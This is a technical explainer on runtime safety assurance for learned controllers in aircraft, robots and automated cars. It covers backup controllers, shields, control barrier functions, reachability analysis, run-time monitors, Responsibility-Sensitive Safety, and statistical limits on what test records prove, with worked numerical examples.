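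The U.S. Air Force reports that Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. If future recoveries resemble those in the tests, this suggests a failure rate below about one in 550 recoveries, with 95% confidence. That is strong test evidence, but it falls far short of the standard Hobbs and colleagues cite for the worst failures in commercial aviation, which is one failure in a billion flight hours.

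In an account written before the summer of 2022, AFRL credits the system with saving ten aircraft and eleven pilots, most recently in July 2020. The total may now be higher. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that work to expand and upgrade the system was still under way that spring.

The manoeuvre can be simple because the ground doesn't move or react, and engineers can map it in advance. The air above an aircraft is also usually empty, so climbing moves it away from danger. The same response works whether the pilot is unconscious, confused or distracted, so the system doesn't have to work out which. Even so, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes nearly three decades of research behind the system.

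Collisions between aircraft are harder to prevent because the obstacle moves. AFRL has also developed a system that handles both kinds of collision, and demonstrated it in flight in 2017. Each aircraft must share its position and speed with the others over a fast, encrypted radio link. When AFRL published its account, the lack of a suitable link for operational use was the only technical problem keeping the system out of service.

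### Traffic has no empty sky

Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car's backup plan could be to steer to the side of the road and stop. On a quiet road, this may work nearly as well as pulling up does for an F-16. In dense traffic, other vehicles may block the way to the roadside, and a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind. If the environment model allows for such a collision, a stationary car is not always in the recoverable set.

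Other drivers can also take a car out of the recoverable set. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s when another cuts in five metres ahead at 10 m/s and brakes. If the first car brakes immediately and both slow at 6 m/s², it remains 5 m/s faster and hits the car in front after one second. The main controller may not have made an error, and the decision module had no better action available. Roboticists call such a situation an inevitable collision state.

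To rule this out, a proof has to assume a limit on how closely other drivers cut in, so the modeller's dilemma returns. But the model now has to describe only behaviour that affects safety, not everything else that good driving requires.

The problem would be easier if all the agents cooperated. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives every robot in a group its own backup controller and decision module, and each pair of robots shares the responsibility for staying apart. The paper proves that the whole group is safe if every member follows the scheme. The proof doesn't cover a street with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, because they don't follow it.

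### A learned driver beside a conventional one

Musau and colleagues tested a learned driver with a conventional backup on simulated one-tenth-scale cars. The learned driver was a neural network that steered from camera images and had learned to follow the centre of a track without obstacles. The decision module computed a reachable set for the next second, assuming that other cars would keep their speed and direction. The backup steered towards the largest gap at no more than 0.3 m/s, and stopped if anything came within half a metre. The researchers had not verified the backup, so their experiment tested the switching method but did not establish a full guarantee.

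At 1.5 m/s on a track with obstacles, the learned driver collided in every run without the backup. With the backup, it still collided in four of five runs in one setting, but in none of five with one more car on the track. With so few runs, this difference is hard to explain.

Adding a backup can also increase collisions. One conventional main controller had no collisions at 0.5 m/s without the decision module and backup, but adding them led to a collision in every run in one traffic setting. The other cars were driving at 0.5 m/s, so one of them may have hit the car from behind while the slower backup was in control, but the collision counts alone cannot confirm this.

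Musau and colleagues eliminated all the collisions in later experiments by having the decision module look much further ahead. As a result, the backup drove much more of the time. Uncertainty about the car's behaviour also increased the backup's share of the driving. When the decision module had exact values for the constants in the car's equations, the learned driver was in control about 80% of the time. When the module had to allow for errors of up to 30%, the learned driver's share fell to 45%. It fell to less than 2% when the module had to allow for errors of up to 45% and the car also had to estimate its own position from its sensors.

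A full-size car with two such controllers would also need separate perception systems for the main controller and the decision module. In the search for failures described earlier, a network overlooked traffic cones in front of an orange car. If the decision module relies on the same network, it will make the same mistake and let the main controller continue. The rover avoided this problem because its decision module needed only the distance to the nearest object, not what the object was. A car can also measure distances with a laser scanner, which may be enough to avoid a parked van. To avoid a cyclist who is about to turn, the decision module must also predict the cyclist's movement, which requires a model of the cyclist.

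## Correcting unsafe actions one at a time

A safety filter interferes less than a backup controller, which takes over completely and sometimes for longer than necessary. The filter checks every action the main controller proposes, changes it only as much as safety requires, and leaves the main controller in charge of the next decision.

### Shields for systems with finitely many states

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a filter called a shield, which an algorithm computes by treating control as a game. The main example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learned controller opens and closes the inlet valve to save energy, but it isn't given the relationship between energy use and water level. The specification Φ requires that the tank never overflow or run dry, and that the valve stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit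 wear. In the environment model E, 0 to 1 litre flows out per second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open.

Each second, the environment chooses the flows within these limits and the controller chooses the valve's position. The environment wins if Φ ever fails. The algorithm looks for the states from which the controller can always avoid losing:

1. It starts with all states in which Φ has not failed.
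2. It removes every state in which each available action could lead out of the set, for some choice by the environment.
3. It repeats the second step until there is nothing more to remove.

This resembles the backward search in model checking, but here one safe action is enough to keep a state in the set. In the states that remain, the shield blocks every action that could lead out of the set. At least one action is always left, because the algorithm has already removed every state without a safe action.

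The tank's game has 602 states. The shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds and could let in six litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds four litres, because three could drain away while the valve has to stay closed. Between these levels, the learned controller can open or close the valve freely, as long as it leaves the valve in each position for at least three seconds.

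A shield can remove unsafe actions from the controller's options before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Replacement also works for a controller that has finished training and was not designed for a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible given E, meaning that a shield blocks an action only if it could lead to an unavoidable violation in some environment consistent with E.

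In one test, a simulated car learned to drive round a block. With a shield it learned faster and never crashed, while without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In another, a learned player controlled a submarine in the video game Seaquest. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the player's scores were about the same as without it. The player saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator, and a car on a real street has no such source of exact facts.

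The guarantee also depends on E. If a pipe bursts and the water level falls faster than E allows, the algorithm treats the controller as having won the game, so the shield stops blocking actions. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

Shields also become very large in complicated environments. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), a survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, describes a version that analyses only the next few steps, between decisions. The analysis has no guaranteed time limit, so this version suits systems that can safely wait. Another version blocks an action if the probability of staying safe after it is too low. Researchers have used such shields in 31 Atari games, looking a limited number of steps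 ahead.

### Barrier functions for continuous systems

A car's speed and distance vary continuously, so a shield cannot list its states. Engineers can instead use a control barrier function h, a formula that gives a number for each state and counts the state as safe when h ≥ 0. The barrier functions described earlier certify one fixed controller. A control barrier function limits the actions of any controller, through the condition

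dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero it must fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If h starts at h₀, it is therefore at least h₀e^(−αt) after time t, so it never becomes negative.

If the main controller proposes the action u₀, the filter finds the action u that solves

minimise (u − u₀)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

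For many vehicles and robots this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.

Take a car heading for a stationary obstacle, with speed v, brakes that can slow it by a, and no reaction delay. A suitable function is the distance left over after full braking:

h = gap − v²/(2a)

The gap shrinks at the rate v, and u is the car's acceleration, so dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Putting this into the condition gives a limit on u:

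u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

With v = 15 m/s, a = 6 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, the braking distance is 18.75 metres and the limits are as follows.

| Gap | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 41.25 m | 2.25 m/s² | The car may still accelerate |
| 40 m | 21.25 m | −1.75 m/s² | It must brake at 1.75 m/s² or more |
| 18.75 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² | It must brake fully |

When the gap is 60 metres, the filter allows the main controller to accelerate at 1 m/s², but reduces a proposed 3 m/s² to 2.25 m/s². When the gap is 40 metres and the controller proposes to hold its speed, the filter brakes at 1.75 m/s².

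The choice of α determines how early the filter acts. With α = 0.5, a car that wants to hold 15 m/s has to start slowing at 48.75 metres. With α = 2, it can wait until 26.25 metres, but then has to brake more sharply. Both settings are safe in the model, so an engineer can choose between a smooth ride and a faster one. The condition has to hold at every instant, but a computer acts at intervals, so a real filter needs an extra margin, as the switching rule did.

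In this example the filter can always find an allowed action, because full braking satisfies the condition whenever h ≥ 0. This guarantee depends on the value of a, and on ice the filter would command braking that the tyres cannot deliver. Moving obstacles require further assumptions. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applies the method to cruise control behind a car whose speed varies, but it assumes a bound on the force that car can use to change its speed.

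Finding h is usually the hard part. According to the survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the work needed can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Könighofer and colleagues write that simple linear forms of h are easy to compute but make the filter overcautious.

Replacing an unsafe action with the nearest allowed one isn't always best, because it can leave the system at the edge of safety. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* cites Fisac and colleagues, who argue that a system performs better when the real environment is uncertain if the filter instead chooses the action that leads furthest from danger.

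### Computing the largest safe set

The braking formula gives the exact limit for a car that can only brake. There may be no such formula for a car that can also steer, or for a drone flying in gusty wind. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the limit instead, much as the game did for the tank.

Let ℓ(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with a negative value for a failure. Let V(x) be the smallest margin the system will ever have from then on if the controller always does its best. With f(x, a) as the state that follows action a, V satisfies

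V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over all actions a of V(f(x, a))}

A program starts by setting V equal to ℓ everywhere, then applies this formula to every state until the values stop changing. Suppose a road is divided into cells and a car's speed is the number of cells it moves per step. At each step, the car can reduce its speed by one before it moves. A car at speed 3 with two free cells ahead starts with V = 2. After the first update, V is 0, because the car can at best slow to speed 2 and use up both cells. After the second, V is −1, because the car must move one more cell before it can stop. Later updates leave V at −1, and the negative value means that the car can already no longer avoid a collision.

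The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set, which contains every state from which some controller could keep the system safe. A backup controller's recoverable set may be smaller than this but not larger. E can also include disturbances such as wind, and the formula then assumes the worst disturbance at each step. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a tutorial, notes that these disturbances must have known bounds.

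The usual method stores V at the points of a grid. This grid grows as quickly with each added variable as the grids for checking certificates. With 100 points per axis, a six-variable grid has 10¹² points. Storing them at four bytes each would take four terabytes, and every update would have to consider the possible actions at every point. *A Tree Structure Approach to Reachability Analysis* (Alla, Dower and Liu, 2022) puts the practical limit at four variables on a standard computer, and *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts it at five. Two cars need eight variables, because each has two coordinates, a heading and a speed.

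### What a filter costs in performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not make a learned controller slower or clumsier in the long run. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it would take the system out of the largest safe set. The controller learns with this filter as part of its environment.

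The proof relies on the fact that a perfect filter never changes the actions of a controller that is already safe, so the best safe controller earns as much reward with the filter as without it. Any controller becomes safe when its actions pass through the filter, so no filtered controller can earn more reward than the best safe one. A training method that finds the best controller for the filtered environment therefore finds the best safe behaviour.

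An unsafe controller may still be faster than any safe one. The theorem assumes that the environment's rules stay the same over time, which is doubtful if other drivers adapt to the car. Nobody can compute a perfect filter on a grid for systems with many variables.

Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated wheeled robot. One task was to reach a goal without touching pillars or walls, and another was to drive fast round a circle between walls. Controllers trained with a filter had final scores at least as high as those trained without one. In the circle task, one of the filters also sped up learning and led to a clearly higher score, probably because the robot wasted less time on attempts that ended at the wall.

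Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured what happens when engineers add or remove a filter after training. They used a predictive safety filter, which searches at each step for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. The sequence must also obey every limit and end in a set of states where a simple controller can keep the drone safe. Like the stored plans of the Black-Box Simplex design, this search avoids computing the whole safe set in advance.

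A simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, with a maximum score of 250 for following it exactly. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone could not get a perfect score without leaving that area. The table shows average scores.

| How the network was trained | Score without filter | Score with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without filter | 222 | 200 |
| Without filter, with a penalty for breaking limits | 222 | 210 |
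| With filter, and a small penalty for each correction | 31 | 214 |
| With filter, and a penalty ten times as large | 211 | 211 |

Adding the filter after ordinary training reduced the score by about 10%. The network had learned to fly where the filter did not allow it and repeatedly tried to do so, which made the drone's movements jerky, a problem known as chattering. The network trained with the filter scored 214 and gave much smoother commands.

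However, the simple penalty for breaking limits scored almost as well, at 210. Scores typically varied by about 14 points, so the advantage of training with the filter over using the penalty is small and uncertain. The scores without a filter are not a fair baseline for measuring how much safety lowers the score, because all of those networks broke the limits.

The clearest benefit was during training. The ordinary network broke a limit in 83% of its training steps, compared with 0.22% for the network trained with the filter and the small penalty. This difference matters a great deal if a robot has to learn on real hardware. But each training step took about five times as long to compute.

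The score of 31 shows how much a network can depend on its filter. A larger penalty for corrections largely removed this dependence, though the networks still broke limits when flying without the filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) reports that a humanoid robot trained with a barrier filter continued to behave safely on stairs after the filter was removed. This is encouraging evidence that training with a filter can teach safe behavior, but the formal guarantee applies only while the filter is running.

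On a real drone, with the filter on, the ordinary network scored 264 out of a possible 375. The network trained with a penalty for breaking limits scored 312, and the best network trained with the filter scored 316. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew each network only five times. They also had to set a bound on the error in the filter's model of the drone. The largest error they had measured on the drone was 0.1267, but they set the bound at 0.0515 because they considered many of the large errors to be outliers. The filter's guarantee doesn't cover the measured errors above that bound.

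More recent work follows the same approach. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same learned filter in training and deployment, so that robots learn strategies that need few corrections. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) retrains a humanoid's finished controller to work with an existing filter, and gives the controller information about the filter's limits.

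### Learning the safe set

When a grid would be too large, a neural network can learn to approximate V from simulated experience. This makes the safe set itself a learned component. Oh and colleagues tried two ways of using such a network on their wheeled robot, which had more than 40 observed variables.

One filter used the network's estimate of V without checking it. It reduced violations during training but did not eliminate them. The other filter used a learned safety controller. Before allowing an action, it simulated that action followed by the safety controller's actions, and confirmed that the robot would come to a stop without hitting anything. This filter had no violations in five training runs on either task.

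The second filter restores the guarantee because, as with certificates, the final check doesn't rely on anything learned. But the check needs a trustworthy model of the robot's movement and a state known to be safe, and neither is available in dense traffic. The experiments took place in simulation, where a stationary robot was always safe.

### Filters for spills

Some hazards are easy for a person to recognise but very hard to describe in equations. If a robot lifts an open bag of sweets by the closed end, the sweets may fall out. To predict this from physics, an engineer would need to model the soft bag, the gripper and every sweet inside, even though the sweets are hidden from the camera.

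Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for this problem from camera images. They recorded 1,300 attempts, of which 1,000 consisted of random movements, 150 showed a robot arm lifting a bag of Skittles without a spill, and 150 showed spills. They then trained three components:

- A world model turns each pair of camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it.
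- A classifier decides whether a latent state shows a spill, based on images that people labelled. It takes the place of ℓ.
- Another network learns V from futures that the world model predicts, without further experiments on the robot.

During operation, the filter predicts the next latent state. If that state's estimated V is too low, the filter replaces the proposed action with one from a learned safety controller.

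To test the filter, the researchers deliberately trained an unsafe controller on lifts of a sealed bag, from which nothing could spill. With an open bag, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs on its own and in four of 15 with the filter. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. The filter did not hinder a well-trained controller, which dropped a single sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

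In a simulated task, a robot had to pick up a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% of 50 runs and increased successes from 64% to 80%. An alternative filter on a strict setting still had failures in 22% of runs and left the task unfinished in 70%.

These are useful improvements for hazards that other filters cannot handle. But they fell well short of a guarantee in a simpler test, where the exact answer could be computed on a grid. A simulated car had to avoid one round obstacle, starting from 250 states in which an exact controller could always avoid it. The safety controller that learned from images succeeded in 240. One that learned from the car's exact position succeeded in 246, so some of the errors came from learning V and not from the images.

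The filter for sweets also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with plain and peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network recognised the new bags as similar, but that the world model could not predict how they would move.

A world model can also make an unfamiliar situation seem safer than it is. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example in which a robot is about to enter a region missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the robot will suddenly appear somewhere safe, so the filter does not intervene. Such filters can therefore miss even kinds of failure that appeared in their training data.

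Researchers have tried several remedies. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) adds errors to the world model's predictions while the filter learns, much as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability allows for wind. It sets the size of these errors using 200 recordings held out of training. *When World Models Lie* (2026) makes the filter more cautious when the predictions turn out to be wrong. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) aims for a probabilistic guarantee using conformal prediction, the statistical method described earlier, which again depends on representative sample runs.

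*AnySafe* (2025) lets a user change the specification by giving the filter an image of the situation to avoid, so engineers don't have to train a new filter for each hazard. The filter still has to determine which other situations count as similar to the image.

The table shows what happens to the guarantee when all these parts are learned.

| What the proof needs | Car with a barrier function | Filter for spills |
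|---|---|---|
| Φ: which states are failures | The gap is below zero | A classifier's judgement of an image |
| E: what can happen next | Equations of motion and a minimum braking rate | Predictions by a network trained on 1,300 recordings |
| A safe set that the system can always stay in | A formula that anyone can check | A network's estimate of V |

Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no formal assurance because errors can arise in all three components. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, similarly calls such filters "indispensable empirical safeguards even without strict analytic guarantees".

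Better verification could fix only part of this problem. If a verifier proved that the estimate of V was correct, the robot would avoid everything the classifier labels as a spill in every future the world model predicts. But it could still spill real sweets if the classifier or the world model were inaccurate, and the stiffer bags of M&M's show how easily a world model can be wrong.

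## Checking at run time that the assumptions hold

The guarantee for a safety filter or backup controller holds only while the environment fits the model E. Neither component can detect that the road is icier than the engineers assumed, or that a bag of sweets is stiffer than those in the training data. Engineers can add a run-time monitor, a component that checks a stated condition while the system operates. To protect the guarantee, the monitor has to check the proof's assumptions, and the sensors have to provide enough information to tell whether those assumptions hold.

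### Deriving assumptions that sensors can check

Seshia and colleagues suggested in 2016 that engineers derive such assumptions from the system itself. Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, develops the idea. Engineers don't try to describe the whole street. They analyse the car's controller, brakes and sensors, and work out what the street must be like for the car to satisfy Φ. The resulting assumptions have to meet three requirements:

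- They are sufficient, so Φ holds whenever they do.
- The car can check them as it drives, ideally with an amount of computation that doesn't grow with the length of the drive.
- They fail well before Φ does, which leaves time to slow down or hand over to a person.

Φ also has to change. "Never touch any object" covers objects the car cannot detect, so no monitor can check it. Seshia replaces it with a requirement that covers only the next few seconds and the objects the sensors detect. This only works if the sensors miss nothing that matters, so engineers need a model of the sensors. Seshia expects sensors to be easier to model than streets, because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments.

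In his example, an automated car travels at 20 m/s beside a slow lane with five cars in it, any of which might pull out. The automated car needs 40 metres to stop, and three of the five are further away than that, so it can ignore them. Of the other two, the nearer must move sideways at less than 1 m/s and the further one at less than 0.5 m/s. A laser scanner can measure both speeds, and the car repeats the check every few milliseconds.

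Seshia derived these limits by hand, and the second is too generous. He allows two seconds for the stop, but a car slowing steadily from 20 m/s takes four seconds to stop in 40 metres. The lanes are three metres wide and the cars are two, so the further car only has to move about one metre sideways to get in the way, which it can do in four seconds at 0.25 m/s. The limits also concern only the present moment. A driver drifting at 0.2 m/s now may swerve half a second later, so the proof also needs a bound on how quickly sideways speed can grow, and measuring the current speed cannot confirm that bound.

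Seshia wants algorithms to derive the assumptions, and describes one for a simplified case. The algorithm starts from the kind of game that produces a shield. If the environment can force a violation, the algorithm builds a graph of every way it can do so. It then finds the set of moves to rule out that has the lowest total penalty, considering only moves at least a chosen number of steps before any violation. In a small test, one car had to keep another in view while a third could block the line of sight. The algorithm found three combinations of moves by the other two cars for the monitor to watch for. It doesn't scale to large problems because it has to build the graph explicitly, and it assumes a very simple sensor.

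### ModelPlex

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a method that turns a verified model of a physical system into a monitor, together with a proof that the monitor is correct. Their main example is a water tank that holds at most m litres and currently contains x. The controller chooses a flow f between −1 litre per second (draining) and 1 (filling), and chooses again after at most ε seconds. The tank cannot overflow if the controller always obeys

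−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

because even after ε seconds the level is then at most m. ModelPlex derives three checks from such a model:

- The controller monitor tests each proposed flow against this inequality before the valves move.
- The model monitor tests whether the latest measurement fits the equations. After t seconds, the level should have changed by f·t.
- The prediction monitor allows for a limited error in the equations, and rejects a flow that could lead to an unsafe level if the error were as bad as possible.

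Suppose the limit is 100 litres, the tank contains 98.5, and the controller acts every two seconds. The highest safe flow is 0.75 litres per second. If the controller chooses 0.5, the level should be 99.5 litres two seconds later. If the reading is 99.9 instead, the tank hasn't overflowed, but an extra 0.2 litres per second is coming from a source missing from the model. An alarm set to sound at 100 litres would go off only once it was too late. If the engineers had allowed for an unexplained inflow of up to 0.2 litres per second, the prediction monitor would have limited the flow to 0.55.

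The derivation starts from a logical formula stating that some run of the model leads from the previous measurement to the current one. Computers cannot evaluate this formula quickly during operation, because it contains loops and differential equations. A theorem prover reduces it in advance to simple arithmetic, and proves that whenever the arithmetic holds, the formula does too. Deriving the monitor this way also avoids mistakes people make when writing monitors by hand. For example, the model resets a clock to zero before each interval. A programmer could easily copy this into the monitor as t = 0, although the clock has moved on by the next measurement.

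Real measurements never match the equations exactly, so the monitor needs some slack. Too little causes false alarms, and too much hides real faults. Deciding what to do after an alarm is harder. ModelPlex switches to a fallback action, but engineers verified that action in the same model that has just turned out to be wrong. Mitsch and Platzer can therefore guarantee safety only if they know a bound on how far reality can differ from the model, and otherwise the fallback is only a best effort.

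### Learning agents outside the model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combined these monitors with reinforcement learning. While the measurements fit the model, the learner can choose only actions that the controller monitor allows, but when the measurements stop fitting, the learner can choose any action.

Fulton and Platzer remove the limits at the most uncertain moment because the limits came from a model that no longer applies, and those limits might rule out the only action that would help. Their safety proof holds only while the model is accurate. When it is not, they reward the learner for bringing the measurements back into line with the model's predictions. This reduced the number of unsafe states in experiments they call preliminary.

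*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaces the single model with a set of candidates, each with its own safety proof. The learner takes only actions that are safe in every candidate, and discards a candidate when a measurement contradicts it. A car might start with three models, in which full braking decelerates it at 2, 4 or 6 m/s². At 15 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second, it would initially have to keep 63.75 metres clear ahead. If it tested its brakes on an empty stretch of road and decelerated at 6 m/s², it could discard the other two models and keep only 26.25 metres clear. One version of the algorithm is designed to choose safe actions that can rule out candidates.

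The safety theorem requires one of the candidates to be accurate throughout. If the car reaches ice, a model it has already discarded becomes the right one. The experiments avoided this problem. In a cruise control simulation, an unknown factor changed the effect of the car's acceleration but stayed the same within each episode. The new method caused no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for the 2018 method.

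If the measurements contradict every candidate model, the basic algorithm allows every action, because no model is left to rule any out. Fulton and Platzer say in *Safe AI for CPS* that a system should rely on an unverified model only as a last resort. To make it less likely that every candidate fails, engineers can create more in advance by changing a model and its proof together, for instance by letting a stationary obstacle move in a circle. But someone has to think of each kind of change, so this doesn't solve the problem of variables that nobody has named.

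### What a car may assume about other drivers

A car surrounded by other vehicles cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses this example to introduce Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. The rules are therefore meant to guarantee that a car never causes an accident, though it may still be involved in one, as *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) explains.

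The best-known rule sets the distance to the car in front:

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The rule assumes that the rear car accelerates by at most a until it reacts and then brakes by at least b_min, while the front car brakes by at most b_max. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

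Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

| Part of the formula | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car before it brakes | 7.9 m |
| Rear car while braking from 16.5 m/s | 34.0 m |
| Front car while braking | −14.1 m |
| Required gap | 27.8 m |

A similar rule covers sideways distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) defines a situation as dangerous only if both distances are too short, so cars can drive side by side in separate lanes. When a situation becomes dangerous, the car must carry out a "proper response". *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification study of RSS, describes this as a predefined evasive manoeuvre within a set reaction time. At a safe distance, the car may accelerate and brake freely within its physical limits.

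A monitor can check the rule continuously because the rear car can measure the gap and both speeds, but it cannot measure how hard the car in front can brake. If the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the rear car needs 41.9 metres. With only the required 27.8 metres, it could hit the wreck at up to 10.6 m/s (38 km/h). The rear car's own braking is also uncertain. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 2 m/s², while the car in front is still on dry road, the rear car needs 61.9 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) proposes a different distance formula for edge cases that the original analysis left out.

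*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) states that there would be no collisions if everyone followed RSS, but that it is unrealistic to expect this of all drivers. When someone breaks the rules, RSS helps determine who was responsible, but a driver who cuts in too closely can still injure the passengers of a car that followed every rule. A proof that a car obeys RSS therefore limits the accidents for which the car is to blame, but does not establish how often its passengers will be hurt.

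### Operational design domains

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. For a robotaxi, it might be certain streets, in any weather except snow, at up to 60 km/h. The safety proof only has to cover those conditions, but the car must detect when it is about to leave them. It can easily check its speed and position, but detecting snow is harder, and checking a rule such as "no unusual roadworks" is harder still. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, a University of Waterloo thesis, finds that existing methods do not express these domains directly in numbers, and that there is no general way to monitor them for systems that rely on learning.

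*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* suggests dividing a domain into many small ones, each with its own proof. A car could then keep a long gap to the car ahead on an icy hill and a short one on a flat, dry road. This way, worst-case assumptions reduce performance much less, but the car has to identify the next domain before entering it. If it detects the ice only when its wheels reach it, the gap is already too short.

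*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents a way to learn a monitor from data. The monitor uses a sequence of recent observations to predict whether the system is about to leave its domain. That gives the early warning Seshia asks for, but the prediction comes from another learned component.

### Unfamiliar inputs and conformal prediction

A design domain covers only conditions that someone thought to specify, but detectors of unfamiliar inputs work without such a specification. A common type uses a neural network to convert each camera image into a list of numbers, and raises an alarm if those numbers are too far from the ones for the training images.

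Engineers have to choose the distance at which the detector raises an alarm. If they accept false alarms on 1% of ordinary images, a camera that takes ten images per second will cause 360 false alarms an hour. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets more strange images through. Engineers can measure the rate of false alarms on recorded drives, but they can't measure the rate of missed dangers this way because they have no representative sample of things nobody has seen. The detector works only if the network represents dangerous inputs differently from ordinary ones. For example, a detector built on the image network of the filter for spilled sweets might have missed the stiffer bags.

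Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound the next one, without trying to recognise strange inputs. Suppose engineers compare a network's distance estimates with exact measurements for 99 objects, rank the errors from smallest to largest, and find that the 95th is 1.8 metres. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100, there is a 95% chance that it will be no larger than 1.8 metres. A safety filter can then subtract 1.8 metres from every estimated gap.

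This result is exact and doesn't depend on how the network works. It requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the old and new measurements is equally likely. A measurement on a snowy day after 99 in sunshine violates this. Errors on successive video images also tend to occur together, so they may come in long runs.

The 95% is also an average. If a tenth of the objects are cyclists, the bound could hold for 99% of the other objects and only 60% of the cyclists. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point to recent work on bounds that depend on the state, which can help with such differences. But with any version of this calculation, engineers would need about a billion measurements to get a bound with a failure rate of one in a billion.

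### Monitors that need to see

The water-tank monitor reads a level sensor and does some arithmetic. A monitor for the assumption "no child is about to run out between the parked vans" has to recognise children and vans, so it needs learned perception, which can fail in the same strange scenes as the car's main perception system. A second monitor could check the first, but it would have to recognise the same things. Fulton and Platzer note that specifying correct perception is still an open problem, so a proof cannot show that the main perception system or either monitor recognises these things correctly.

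Engineers can avoid part of this regress by checking something simpler than the scene. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) considers a system whose perception network is too complex to verify. The method analyses the rest of the system to find which network outputs could lead to a violation, and a monitor then checks for those outputs at run time. The monitor doesn't have to interpret the image, but it relies on the model of the rest of the system. Distance sensors like the rover's also work without interpreting the scene, but they cannot detect what a person is about to do.

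Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report "unknown" when its assumptions fail or its uncertainty is too high, so that later components don't treat a guess as a fact. This is sensible, but the component still has to detect that its assumptions have failed.

### How much a clean record proves

Probability gives a way to combine a proof with the chance that its assumptions fail. Over one hour of operation, harm can occur either while the assumptions hold or after one has failed:

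P(harm) = P(harm and assumptions hold) + P(harm and assumptions fail)

The first term is at most the probability of harm given the assumptions. The second is at most the probability that the assumptions fail, since not every failure causes harm. Therefore

P(harm) ≤ P(harm given the assumptions) + P(assumptions fail)

A correct proof can make the first term zero, but it does not affect the second, which is the rate at which the assumptions fail. Better verification therefore cannot lower the bound below that rate.

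A monitor can reduce the harm from those failures. Suppose the assumptions fail once in 10,000 hours, the monitor catches 99% of the failures in time, and the fallback handles 99% of the failures caught. Harm then occurs at most about twice in a million hours. But engineers would have to know both percentages for failures they have not yet seen.

The rate at which the assumptions fail is hard to establish. If they fail with probability p per hour, the chance of no failure in n independent hours is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n hours without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. A million hours without a failure give a limit of three in a million, which is 3,000 times the limit of one in a billion that aviation engineers use for catastrophic failures. To reach that standard, they would need three billion hours without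 a failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night about 340 years.

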